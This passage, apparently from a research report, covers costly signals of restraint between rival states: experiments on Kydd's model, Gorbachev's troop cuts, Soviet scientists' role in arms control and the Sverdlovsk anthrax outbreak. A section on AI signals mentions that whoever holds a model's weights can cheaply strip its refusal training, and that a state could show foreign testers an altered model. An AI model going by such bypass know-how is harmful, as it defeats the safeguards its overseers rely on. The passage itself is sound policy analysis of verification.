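Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. In each game the software paired two players at random and told each whether they had a trustworthy or an exploitative state's payoffs. Players knew only the probability that the other was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. On the main issue, a trustworthy player earned $1 from mutual cooperation, $0.67 from exploiting the other, $0.33 from mutual competition and nothing from cooperating alone. An exploitative player earned $1 from exploiting the other and $0.67 from mutual cooperation, and the other payoffs were the same. The stakes on the first issue were between 0.2 and 2 times those on the main issue. After seeing the other's first move, players guessed the other's type, for $0.50 if they were right, and stated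 how confident they were.

Across 8,046 observations, the players broadly behaved as Kydd's mechanism implies. Two trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first issue was medium-sized. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first issue was smallest and nearly 85% when it was largest. Players also found cooperation more convincing when the stakes were higher.

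But players cooperated disappointingly little, even though Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen favourable conditions. The model predicted that two trustworthy players would always cooperate on the main issue in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Across all levels of trust combined, the actual rate peaked at just over 40%. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was two thirds, it peaked at 54%. When that chance was one third, two trustworthy players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even with first issues of middling size. These results gave little support to Kydd's suggestion that states can overcome any amount of initial mistrust.

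Much of the shortfall came from excessive pessimism. Trustworthy players competed at first in 43.4% of the cases where cooperating would have paid better. For instance, with a two-thirds chance of a trustworthy partner and a first issue of size 0.6, cooperating at first earned an average of $0.91 and competing earned $0.65. After seeing the other player cooperate, players who had wrongly competed raised their trust by an average of 0.189, while players who had cooperated raised theirs by 0.254. Those who had wrongly competed also guessed the other player's type correctly only 65% of the time, against 79% for those who had cooperated. If a government in the running example started with trust of 0.4, the smaller increase would leave it just below 0.6 and the larger one would take it above. Whether a costly signal works may therefore depend on who is in office when it arrives.

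Yoder and Haynes tested undergraduates playing for a dollar, so their results may not apply to national security officials. They grant that experienced policymakers might follow the model more closely, although the students did not improve with practice. The students also had an easier task in one respect, because they knew the true odds that their partner was trustworthy, while governments argue about those odds for decades.

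A separate set of experiments suggests that a small cost often does nothing to make a signal more believable. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether later conduct changes it. *Sunk costs* are incurred at once and cannot be recovered, like the money spent on building a military base. *Installment costs* come later whatever happens, like the cost of running the base. *Tied-hands costs* arise only if the sender breaks its word. *Reducible costs* are incurred at once, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. Quek found that signals with low sunk, installment or tied-hands costs were no more credible than signals with no cost, and that credibility rose sharply only when those costs were high. Even small reducible costs, however, made a signal more credible. His examples mostly concern threats and promises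 to defend allies, so the pattern may not carry over fully to reassurance.

The receiving government's own policy also affects how much it can learn. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) presents a model in which strict reciprocity, rewarding every cooperative act and punishing every hostile one, gives hostile states such a strong reason to cooperate that their cooperation stops being informative. In the inspection example, an exploitative state gained 4 from being trusted and lost 5 by admitting inspectors. If its rival also promised an immediate reward worth 1.5 for admitting them, the state's total gain would be 5.5, and it would let them in. A government that withholds such rewards learns more about what its rival will do later, but it forgoes the short-term cooperation they would have produced.

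### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. *U.N. Address* (1988), published by the Los Angeles Times, shows that he announced the cut as unilateral, separate from the conventional arms talks then being prepared in Vienna. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991. A news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, put Soviet forces at 5.3 million, so the cut was a little over 9%. The tank withdrawal was probably the stronger signal, because tank divisions could be used in a surprise attack.

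Gorbachev's military cuts were a good signal by the standards of Kydd's model. The Soviet state itself gave up the forces, Western intelligence could watch the tanks leave, and he had not made the cuts conditional on a Western reward. Kydd used the model to discuss Gorbachev's strategy of reassurance.

The signal took time to work. President Reagan said history would regard the Soviet troop cut as important if Moscow carried it out "speedily and in full". His successor, George H. W. Bush, was assembling a team that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes as distinctly more sceptical of Gorbachev's motives. The introduction to *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, in the RRCHNM's online collection of documents on 1989, notes that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still outnumber NATO's after the cuts.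 Some of Bush's officials suspected a scheme to split West Germany from the United States. History News Network's *Gorbachev was prepared for rapid arms control progress* argues that Bush lost at least a year of possible arms reductions by asking for time to review the issues.

The suspicion had some basis. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* described one of Gorbachev's aims as depriving the West of its "implacable and terrible enemy". According to documents that the National Security Archive (2018) published, senior Italian officials complained that the public's fading fear of the Soviet Union would make it hard to keep up defence spending. An exploitative Soviet leader would have welcomed that result, and so would also have had some reason to make the speech.

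Mearsheimer's point about Soviet weakness is the more serious objection. A state that can no longer afford its army gives up less by sending troops home, so the cuts are weaker evidence that it is trustworthy. Suppose that a trustworthy Soviet Union would have made these cuts with probability 0.9, and a prosperous exploitative one with probability 0.2. Seeing the cuts would then raise an observer's confidence that the Soviet Union was trustworthy from 0.4 to 0.75. If near-bankruptcy raised an exploitative Soviet Union's probability of making the cuts to 0.6, that confidence would rise only to 0.5.

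Trust of 0.5 falls short of the 0.6 needed in the running example, but the cuts also lowered the trust needed, because a smaller Soviet force in Eastern Europe could do less damage if Western leaders had misjudged Soviet intentions. If the loss from being exploited fell from 3 to 1.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.43, and trust of 0.5 would be enough. So even if the economy explains much of Gorbachev's decision, the West could reasonably have responded with restraint. His choice of which forces to cut also counts against a purely economic explanation. An exploitative leader who was short of money would have had good reason to keep his forward tank divisions and save elsewhere.

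### Signals a state could send about AI

A 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied Quek's four types of cost to AI. Its examples are public commitments to test models (tying hands), spending on test facilities (sunk cost), sustained accounting for the chips in data centres (installment cost), and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible cost).

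The list is useful, but a signal can carry a cost of the right type and still not be believable. Any government would like to know whether its own models are dangerous, so an exploitative state would build test facilities too. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting models to follow their developers' rules, which companies and governments want anyway. A rival has to ask who bears the cost of the signal, whether that cost would be higher for an exploitative state, and whether anyone outside can check.

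| Signal | Who pays | How an exploitative state could fake it | What the rival can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations of the state's own models | The developer, mainly in embarrassment and lost secrecy | Publish harmless results and keep the strongest model hidden | Results for models it can run itself |
| Pause in training without inspection | Whoever owns the idle chips | Go on training in secret | Very little |
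| Pause in training with inspection | The owner of the chips, and the state through lost secrecy and progress | Use a data centre that inspectors do not know about | Declared sites, and others only if it can find them |
| Access for the rival's testers | The developer and the state, through exposed secrets | Show a weakened or altered model | The version its testers receive |
| Chips kept in a third country | The state, if it breaks its word | Build up a separate stock at home | The chips held abroad |

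Published evaluations require the least sacrifice of these signals and are the easiest to fake. Even a result that the rival's scientists could confirm would reveal little about the state's intentions, because a state that planned to exploit its rival's restraint could publish it too.

An inspected pause is closer to the inspection that cost an honest state 1 and a dishonest one 5. Patell and Guest explain why the dishonest state's cost might be much lower in practice. A rival would have to verify that the other country's known models are as described and that it has no hidden powerful models. Ruling out hidden models might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country, which few governments would tolerate. Until that is possible, inspectors can mainly confirm that the declared data centres are idle.

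How much a pause reveals about a state's intentions also depends on whether that state is ahead. Yoder argues that a rising power's cooperation is weak evidence of how it will act later, because a hostile one would also cooperate while it was weak. He gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had good reason to accept American-led rules whatever it intended, since doing so protected its economic growth. A state that is behind in AI may welcome a joint pause either because it wants lasting limits or because it wants time to catch up. The leading state has more to lose, so its offer to pause is better evidence of its intentions.

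In the United States, private companies own most of the relevant chips and would bear much of the cost of a pause. A rival would therefore learn about the companies' intentions rather than the government's, unless the government had ordered the pause or put something of its own at risk. Markets could in theory pass some of the cost on to the government. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models leaders whose promises lead businesses to make expensive changes in expectation of cooperation. A leader who meant to break his promise would be reluctant to impose that expense on his own businesses for nothing, so the promise becomes more believable. A government that announced a lasting limit on AI training might likewise cause its companies to cancel data centres. But in the model, promises can fully reveal a leader's intentions in imperfect markets only if businesses prefer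 cooperation to the status quo, and many AI investors would prefer to keep building.

Giving a rival's testers access to a model is a more serious gesture because even an honest state risks its secrets by doing so. The testers can learn much more by examining what the model does than by reading a report about it, but their findings may not stay true. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo common techniques for making it refuse requests. A model that refused to plan a cyberattack for foreign testers might therefore be altered afterwards to plan one for its own government.

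Keeping chips abroad would put more at stake. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place a significant number of chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. A dishonest United States would therefore lose more than an honest one, which would keep the use of its chips. Kydd argues that a believable signal needs this difference. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this at present.

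Even a well-designed signal could become less believable as AI improves. Patell and Guest warn that a penalty that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a state that expects a decisive lead and rapid economic growth. In the inspection example, being trusted was worth 4 to an exploitative state, and inspectors needed a 37.5% chance of catching it. If more powerful AI raised that value to 12 and the other figures stayed the same, they would need a chance of about 69%.

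## When experts reach decision-makers: Soviet scientists and unofficial dialogues

A leader sends a costly signal only if somebody persuades him that it is worth sending. During the last two decades of the Cold War, scientists with friends and colleagues in the United States did some of this persuading in Moscow. Scholars still dispute how much difference they made, but theirs is probably the best-documented case of ideas passing from unofficial talks to a leader and then into policy.

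### What makes leaders listen

The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term *epistemic community* in 1992. It means a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and have a claim to advise governments. Physicists form such a community if they all think that missile defences make nuclear war more likely and want a treaty against them, but friendship alone is not enough.

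In Haas's account, these experts have most influence when leaders are uncertain, often because a crisis or a new technology has made familiar advice unreliable. They also need to agree among themselves, since a leader who hears conflicting opinions can choose the one he likes. It helps if some of them hold government posts, because they can then give advice when a decision is being made without waiting to be invited, as outsiders must.

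The leader's uncertainty has to be real, though. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that the more clearly a government's circumstances point to one policy, the less it matters who proposes it. A bankrupt state that cuts its army on a physicist's advice would probably have done so on anyone's advice. Anyone who credits scientists with a decision therefore has to show that the leaders could plausibly have decided otherwise.

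The organisation of the state also affects how much influence scientists have. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, tried to explain why Soviet scientists and their Western allies achieved more under one-party rule than in the freer politics that followed. A centralised state gives outsiders few ways to reach its leaders, and the ruling party controls that access. But once the leader accepts an idea, he can order everyone else to carry it out. After 1989 scientists had better access and could campaign for disarmament much more openly, but so could everybody who opposed it, and the scientists achieved less.

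Records that Evangelista found in the Central Committee's archive show how restricted experts' access to Soviet decision-makers could be. On 5 January 1960 Joseph Rotblat wrote to a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences on behalf of the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought scientists from East and West together to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. He proposed a meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disagreements in the official talks on a nuclear test ban. Three weeks later the Academy's president asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation. The party's Secretariat, one of the most powerful bodies in the country, took up the question on 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

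The freer politics after 1989 gave opponents of arms control the same opportunities. Military officers in the new Soviet legislature argued for continuing nuclear tests unless the United States agreed to stop as well. American supporters of missile defence also began looking for allies in Moscow. By November 1990 one of them, Keith Payne, was citing a Soviet military journal as evidence that the Soviet Union was coming to accept such defences.

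Evangelista also observed that the American members of the network gained influence in Washington in the early 1990s, after Bill Clinton became president, just as their Russian colleagues were losing theirs. Access to a friendly administration therefore matters in a decentralised state too. If the paradox holds generally, a scientist whom a senior leader trusts could achieve more in Beijing today than in Washington, though she would find it harder to get a hearing.

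### Missile defence, 1967–1972

When American leaders proposed limits on missile defences at a summit in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea. Missile defences kill nobody, but a country that could shoot down most of its enemy's missiles might think it could strike first and survive the reply. Its enemy, fearing this, would build more missiles to get through. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited both countries' defences.

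The scientists reached the leadership through Pugwash and a smaller offshoot, the US–Soviet Study Group on arms control. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) examines the two together. American participants explained why they thought defences dangerous, Soviet participants came to agree, and some of them then made the case at home. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who was not a neutral judge because he was a leading member of the scientists' network in the 1980s, credited their change of position with contributing to the treaty in Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* (1989).

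Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study published on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested this account by dividing it into three claims: that the talks changed Soviet scientists' minds, that nothing else would have done so, and that the scientists then changed their government's position. Rani relied mostly on Evangelista's research and rated the evidence for the third claim, the hardest to establish, as positive but weak. Rani thought it about equally likely that the scientists' concerns had been important in swaying Soviet leaders and that the leaders would have agreed to limits even if nobody had convinced them that defences were destabilising.

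In a reply to a reader, Rani suggested that Soviet negotiators probably wouldn't have proposed extensive limits themselves without the talks, but that the treaty probably didn't depend on them, since Moscow might eventually have accepted an American proposal. The reader, who was writing a doctoral thesis on arms control, pointed out that the agreement also needed official negotiations and a private channel between Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

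The best rival explanation is that Soviet leaders learned the argument through those official channels. American experts had already persuaded their own government, so American negotiators could have conveyed it without Pugwash. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to favor a treaty. Using sources that scholars had not previously studied systematically, Kubbig (1998) called the Pugwash scientists icebreakers and confirmed that the conferences mattered as a forum for communication, but also found evidence of the conferences' limitations.

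Soviet economic decline, which is prominent in explanations of the 1980s, explains less about this decision. Brooks and Wohlforth cite a CIA estimate, which they think was too favorable to the Soviet Union, that the Soviet economy peaked relative to the American one in 1970, at 57% of American output. Growth had been slowing since 1960, but the sharp deterioration began in the mid-1970s, after the treaty. The leaders who signed it were not yet trying to rescue a failing superpower, so advice had more scope to influence them.

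The scientists brought home an argument about weapons that Soviet physicists could check. If a missile defence would be expensive, easy to overwhelm and likely to provoke a larger American arsenal, Moscow would lose little by giving it up, even if it misjudged American intentions. In the rule for restraint, a smaller possible loss *l* reduces the trust a government needs, so the scientists did not have to convince the Kremlin that Americans were trustworthy.

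The treaty restrained both sides, but only on missile defence. Rani concluded that missile defence turned out to be something of a side issue in slowing the arms race, and that Pugwash had little if any influence on the limits the two countries placed on offensive missiles. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

### The test moratorium, 1985–1987

In the 1980s, Soviet scientists had much more direct access to the country's leaders. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives a first-hand account of this access. The central figure was Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy. In December 1984 the Central Committee invited him to accompany one of its younger members, Mikhail Gorbachev, on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev became Soviet leader three months later, and Velikhov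 became one of his close advisers.

Gorbachev's first nuclear initiative was to stop underground tests unilaterally from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He meant the moratorium to last until the end of the year, but extended it through 1986.

Others besides Velikhov could reach the leadership. Evangelista traces part of the idea's history through Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who helped to found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. In June 1984 Lown gave a speech to the organisation's congress titled "The Urgency of a Unique Initiative". His Soviet partner in the organisation, Evgenii Chazov, was physician to the Kremlin's leaders, which would have given him time alone with them.

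The seismic stations show most clearly how the scientists worked. Critics of a test ban said that the Soviet Union could cheat by exploding bombs in huge caverns, which they claimed would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. In Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov proposed an independent laboratory to detect explosions and declared, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." In May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov did need permission, and he spent the weekend getting government approval before he signed.

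American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, placing the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise. They chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, because a small nuclear test can stand out there. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, the trace shows a distant earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan appears as a tall spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. The teams later set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the local rock carried such signals.

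This was a better signal of restraint than the moratorium alone, since the Soviet government had let foreigners and their instruments near a secret test site. The speed of the decision fits Evangelista's account of a centralised state. In the United States, by contrast, Evangelista reports that most senior officials were unenthusiastic, but junior ones handled many of the details through routine procedures. Permission to export sensitive equipment came through fairly smoothly, but the Soviet visitors had trouble getting visas, which should have been simple. Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

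Abrams (2001), in a review of Evangelista's later book, *Unarmed Forces*, says that the idea for the moratorium did not come from the defence or foreign ministries and was at least partly the work of international groups. In July 1986, before he extended the moratorium for the last time, Gorbachev also met scientists campaigning for a test ban. This is good evidence that the scientists had access to him and helped to put a test ban on his agenda, but it doesn't prove that he would have continued testing without them.

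Gorbachev had other reasons to stop testing. A moratorium put Washington on the defensive before world opinion, whether or not the Americans joined. Nikita Khrushchev had also set a precedent by stopping Soviet tests unilaterally in 1958, and President Eisenhower had followed five months later. Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 probably influenced Gorbachev's decision to extend the moratorium, though he had begun it the year before. The scientists probably affected the form of the policy more than the desire for it. Without Velikhov and Cochran there might well have been a moratorium, but there probably would not have been American seismometers in Kazakhstan.

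The United States kept testing throughout the Soviet moratorium, which President Reagan had no interest in joining. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987, after more than eighteen months. The stations addressed a technical objection to a test ban, but the administration also wanted to test new weapons. It preferred to continue whether or not the Soviet Union stopped, which made it an exploitative state on this issue, in the sense used here, and better evidence of Soviet sincerity could not change its choice.

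It did change some minds in Congress. Christopher Paine, a staff member who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986, barely a month after the seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan. But finding enough support in the Senate took six more years, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

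The law also required the American government to start negotiating a complete test ban, which led to a treaty in 1996. The treaty is not yet in force, but every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has observed it since 1998, according to von Hippel and colleagues. The scientists can reasonably claim some credit for this. However, a leader deciding whether to hold back would want to know what his rival will do this year, and in 1986 the rival was going to keep testing.

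### Separating the missile treaty from Star Wars, 1987

At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Gorbachev would agree to cut long-range and medium-range missiles only as part of a package that also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences in space that critics called Star Wars. Reagan refused the limits. In a directive published as the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he complained that the main purpose of the package was to kill SDI. The National Security Archive (2005) judged that Gorbachev's insistence on the package and Reagan's commitment to SDI together made a breakthrough impossible.

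At the end of February 1987 Gorbachev gave way and offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. That December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev sacrificed the Oka missile, which Savranskaya and Blanton count among the Soviet military's most advanced systems in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*.

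Soviet physicists had spent several years preparing the argument for such a change. After Reagan announced SDI in 1983, Velikhov organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute and later chaired the committee, led studies which concluded that the Soviet Union shouldn't build its own version of SDI, because it could neutralise an American one with countermeasures at a much lower cost. If that was right, Moscow could reduce its missiles without waiting for Reagan to give up his defences. According to Evangelista, Sagdeev also disliked the Soviet propaganda campaign against SDI because it encouraged Soviet designers to work on expensive and unnecessary responses.

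In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from exile two months earlier, argued at an international forum in Moscow for dropping the link to SDI. Later that month Alexander Yakovlev, a senior party official close to Gorbachev, sent him a long memorandum dated 25 February. The National Security Archive (2019) says it contains the most powerful argument for untying the package.

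Yakovlev's memorandum analysed what a group of prominent Americans had said on a visit to Moscow that month for the Council on Foreign Relations, a private association in New York, and did not start from a scientific conference. The group included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. Unofficial contact did reach Gorbachev, but experienced politicians supplied much of the material and a party official passed it on. Gorbachev made his offer within days of the memorandum, so Yakovlev may have been strengthening a case that was already close to winning.

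Brooks and Wohlforth offer the most serious rival explanation. They argue that the ideas of Gorbachev's reformers largely reflected changing material circumstances. In the decade before he took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Before the First World War, Britain's growth had trailed Germany's by only 0.8 points a year, which was enough to alarm British politicians and change the country's foreign policy. Western firms were also sharing technology and spreading production around the world, while the Soviet Union had to make almost everything inside its own bloc. To get Western technology, it first had to become less threatening. *New political thinking reassessed* (1993) describes an earlier literature that also tended to treat Gorbachev's ideas as justifications for what the economy required.

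They tested this explanation by looking at conservative Soviet officials, who felt the economic pressure as much as anyone but resisted reformist ideas from the West. If these officials also supported the new policy, the economy probably mattered more than the ideas. Several did, including Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov and Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee's secretary for defence, who both came from the defence industry and wanted greater integration with Western economies. In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American secretary of state, "My country is in trouble". He said this was why Moscow had made such a lopsided deal on medium-range missiles.

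This is strong evidence about why the Soviet Union wanted a deal, but weaker evidence about why it stopped making limits on SDI a precondition. Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain the broad turn in Soviet strategy, and a country short of money could have pursued that turn in several ways.

By Akhromeev's account, which Evangelista cites, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was ready by December 1987 to separate SDI from the treaty on long-range weapons as well, but Akhromeev and a senior diplomat, Georgii Kornienko, insisted that the Americans renounce missile defences first. All three men faced the same economic decline, so it can't account for their disagreement. Sagdeev later became an informal adviser to Shevardnadze and reported to him directly. It may be fairest to say that economic trouble made the leadership want to cut missiles, while the physicists helped to persuade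 part of it that doing so was safe.

Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, had another explanation for Soviet flexibility. He thought Moscow came to accept inspections on its soil because it had more to learn from inspecting the other side. Evangelista replied that some of the most important Soviet gestures, such as showing Americans a disputed radar station and a laser laboratory, were unilateral and gave Soviet inspectors nothing in return.

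### From unofficial talks to official policy

Rani distinguishes two ways unofficial dialogues might work. Participants may invent new policies and pass them on to officials, or they may build trust that makes each government more confident the other will keep an agreement. The Soviet decisions support the first much better than the second. Friendship still helped, because people who trusted one another could discuss secret and embarrassing subjects more frankly. But scientists usually told leaders what a weapon could do or how inspectors could detect a test. There is little evidence that a scientist changed a leader's mind by reporting that the Americans were decent people.

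The most successful transfer of an idea in the account by von Hippel and colleagues came after 1989, which fits poorly with the paradox of state strength. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached Viktor Mikhailov, then the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested diluting the uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. From 1993 to 2013, the program disposed of 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads, supplied about half the fuel for American reactors and earned roughly $17 billion.

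Neff was speaking directly to a man who would soon run the relevant ministry, so no adviser had to repeat the idea and no leader had to be persuaded to see America differently. The deal also required little trust between the two countries, because each delivery benefited both directly. Russia needed money, and the United States wanted to keep the uranium away from thieves.

Good ideas failed when governments had no such interest in them. Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, worked out how to check a country's claims about the plutonium it had produced. Neutrons gradually change the trace elements in a reactor's graphite, so a sample shows how heavily the reactor has been used. An American government laboratory tested the method and found it accurate, yet no arms control agreement has adopted it. The same joint Soviet–American group proposed a way to verify that warheads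 had been destroyed without revealing their design. The US Department of Energy did not refute the proposal, but questioned its value when nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had.

Scientists could also reach decision-makers through legislators, especially in the United States. In 1987 Velikhov and Cochran took three members of the House, with congressional staff and journalists, to see one of the seismic stations in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel and his co-authors concluded that demonstrations and visits attract far more attention from the public and governments than written papers do. This is sensible advice about gaining access, and it fits the quick vote in the House in 1986.

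### Close to power or independent of it

Staying close to his government let Velikhov arrange things that no independent scientist could have. He could win approval for a foreign project in a weekend. In July 1989, with Gorbachev's support, he borrowed the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet for a day so that American and Soviet physicists could test detectors on a real nuclear warhead.

Sakharov, by contrast, was clearly independent of the Kremlin, but it kept him in exile for years, where his advice had little chance of influencing policy. He could contribute his argument about SDI to the debate in Moscow only after Gorbachev decided to let him speak. The American scientists who worked with Velikhov were independent of the Reagan administration and could not persuade it to stop testing, so they turned to Congress.

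Extending the earlier example shows why the choice between access and independence is awkward. Trust starts at 0.4 and must exceed 0.6 before a government will restrain itself. Suppose an insider can always see the leader but has learned to give welcome advice. When the leader hopes for an agreement, the insider reassures him with probability 0.9 if the rival is trustworthy and 0.6 if it is exploitative. This reassurance raises trust only to 0.5, which is not enough for restraint. An independent expert, who is as discerning as the sceptic in the earlier example, reassures the leader with probability 0.6 if the rival is trustworthy, and her reassurance raises trust to 0.8. But if she gets a hearing only one time in five, she will bring about restraint towards a trustworthy rival just 12% of the time.

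The insider and the expert can do better together. If the insider delivers the expert's report to the leader unaltered four times in five, that figure rises from 12% to 48%. These numbers are invented, but the division of labour resembles what happened in Moscow, where Velikhov had the access and studies by a wider group of physicists supplied much of the argument. The arrangement depends on the insider being willing to deliver a report that the leader may dislike, and on the expert's government leaving her free to write it.

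A scientist's closeness to decision-makers also affects how the other side interprets what the scientist says. The Central Committee decided whether Soviet delegations could attend Pugwash, so Americans had good reason to assume the party had permitted what delegates said about Soviet intentions, though they could still learn from the delegates' equations. The trade-off is worse when governments want neither independent advice nor foreign contacts. Von Hippel and colleagues acknowledge that the present governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington "have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists", but add that few people predicted Gorbachev's reforms either.

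### The dialogues that nobody studies

The published record is a poor guide to what unofficial talks usually accomplish. Pugwash won a Nobel Peace Prize, and Velikhov's friends wrote articles about what they had achieved, but historians rarely write about a dialogue that met for ten years and changed nothing.

Suppose that 100 dialogues had no effect, but rival governments still reached useful agreements on the subjects of five of them. Participants in those five could truthfully say that they had argued for the agreement years before. A researcher who interviewed only those five groups would get the impression that dialogues work.

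Governments are more likely to let scientists meet when relations are already improving, and improving relations also make treaties more likely. Gorbachev's rise helped to produce both Velikhov's influence and the INF Treaty, so we can't tell from their timing how much Velikhov's influence contributed to the treaty. Nobody can run a trial that assigns dialogues to some rivalries and not others. Rani found few formal evaluations of unofficial diplomacy. Stephen Clare's earlier report for the charity Founders Pledge identified one statistical analysis that suggested a positive effect on negotiations, but according to Rani, Clare did not put much weight on it.

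Rani chose Pugwash because it looked like a great success. The justification was that a few very large successes may account for most of the good that dialogues do, so it is useful to know how large the best ones are. That is a fair argument for a foundation deciding whether to fund many dialogues, but it is much less useful to an official who wants to know whether a particular dialogue will lead a rival state to hold back.

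Even the successes are hard to reconstruct. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the conferences' privacy and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Much of the evidence on the 1980s comes from participants, who naturally remember the conversations that seemed to matter.

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* reduced these problems more than most studies did. He followed Soviet decisions on testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin, including periods when scientists made little progress. Besides interviewing the scientists, he used Soviet archives and the memoirs of officials who had opposed them. He concluded that these networks were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. His evidence shows that scientists can influence a rival state's decisions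 when a receptive leader is in power, but he could not show how often scientists should expect to find one.

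## When sincere scientists do not know what their government is doing

The Soviet physicists who advised Gorbachev spoke about missile defences and seismology, which were their own subjects. But a scientist who vouches for her government's conduct usually has to speak about things she has not seen, so she can be wrong even when she is completely honest.

Four things can mislead a scientist's foreign friends about her government. The state may keep secrets from its own scientists, who then sincerely deny what they haven't been told. It may choose who travels, and send people who know little or who already agree with it. Scientists who know better may repeat the official account because they are afraid. Or someone at the meeting may be lying. Closer friendship helps mainly when scientists are afraid, since a frightened colleague may tell a friend in private what she would never say in public,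 but no scientist can share a secret she has never heard.

### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock. People occasionally catch it by handling or eating infected animals, and very rarely by breathing in its spores. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The city had a military microbiology laboratory called Compound 19.

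When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet Union replied that people had eaten infected meat. American intelligence agencies concluded that Compound 19 had released spores into the air. If Compound 19 had been making the spores for weapons, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and producing such weapons.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the agencies' explanation, partly for a good medical reason. In Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, given when he was 94, he recalled that textbooks put anthrax's incubation period at five to seven days, yet new cases had appeared for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have blown past quickly, but people could have kept eating contaminated meat from their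 refrigerators for weeks.

In 1986 the secretary-general of Pugwash passed on Meselson's request to visit Sverdlovsk, but Meselson was invited to Moscow instead. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records what he was told there by four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk in 1979. They said that a meat plant had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal, farmers had fed it to their animals, and private sellers had sold the infected meat. The physicians counted 96 cases and 64 deaths. One of them showed 14 autopsy photographs, and Meselson noted that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in every case.

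In April 1988 three Soviet physicians repeated the account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. That September, in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called it "plausible and consistent with what is known" about earlier outbreaks. He now says that he was reporting what the Russians had told him and did not necessarily believe it. But in the article he calls the story plausible in his own voice and suggests that more Soviet documents might remove any reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural.

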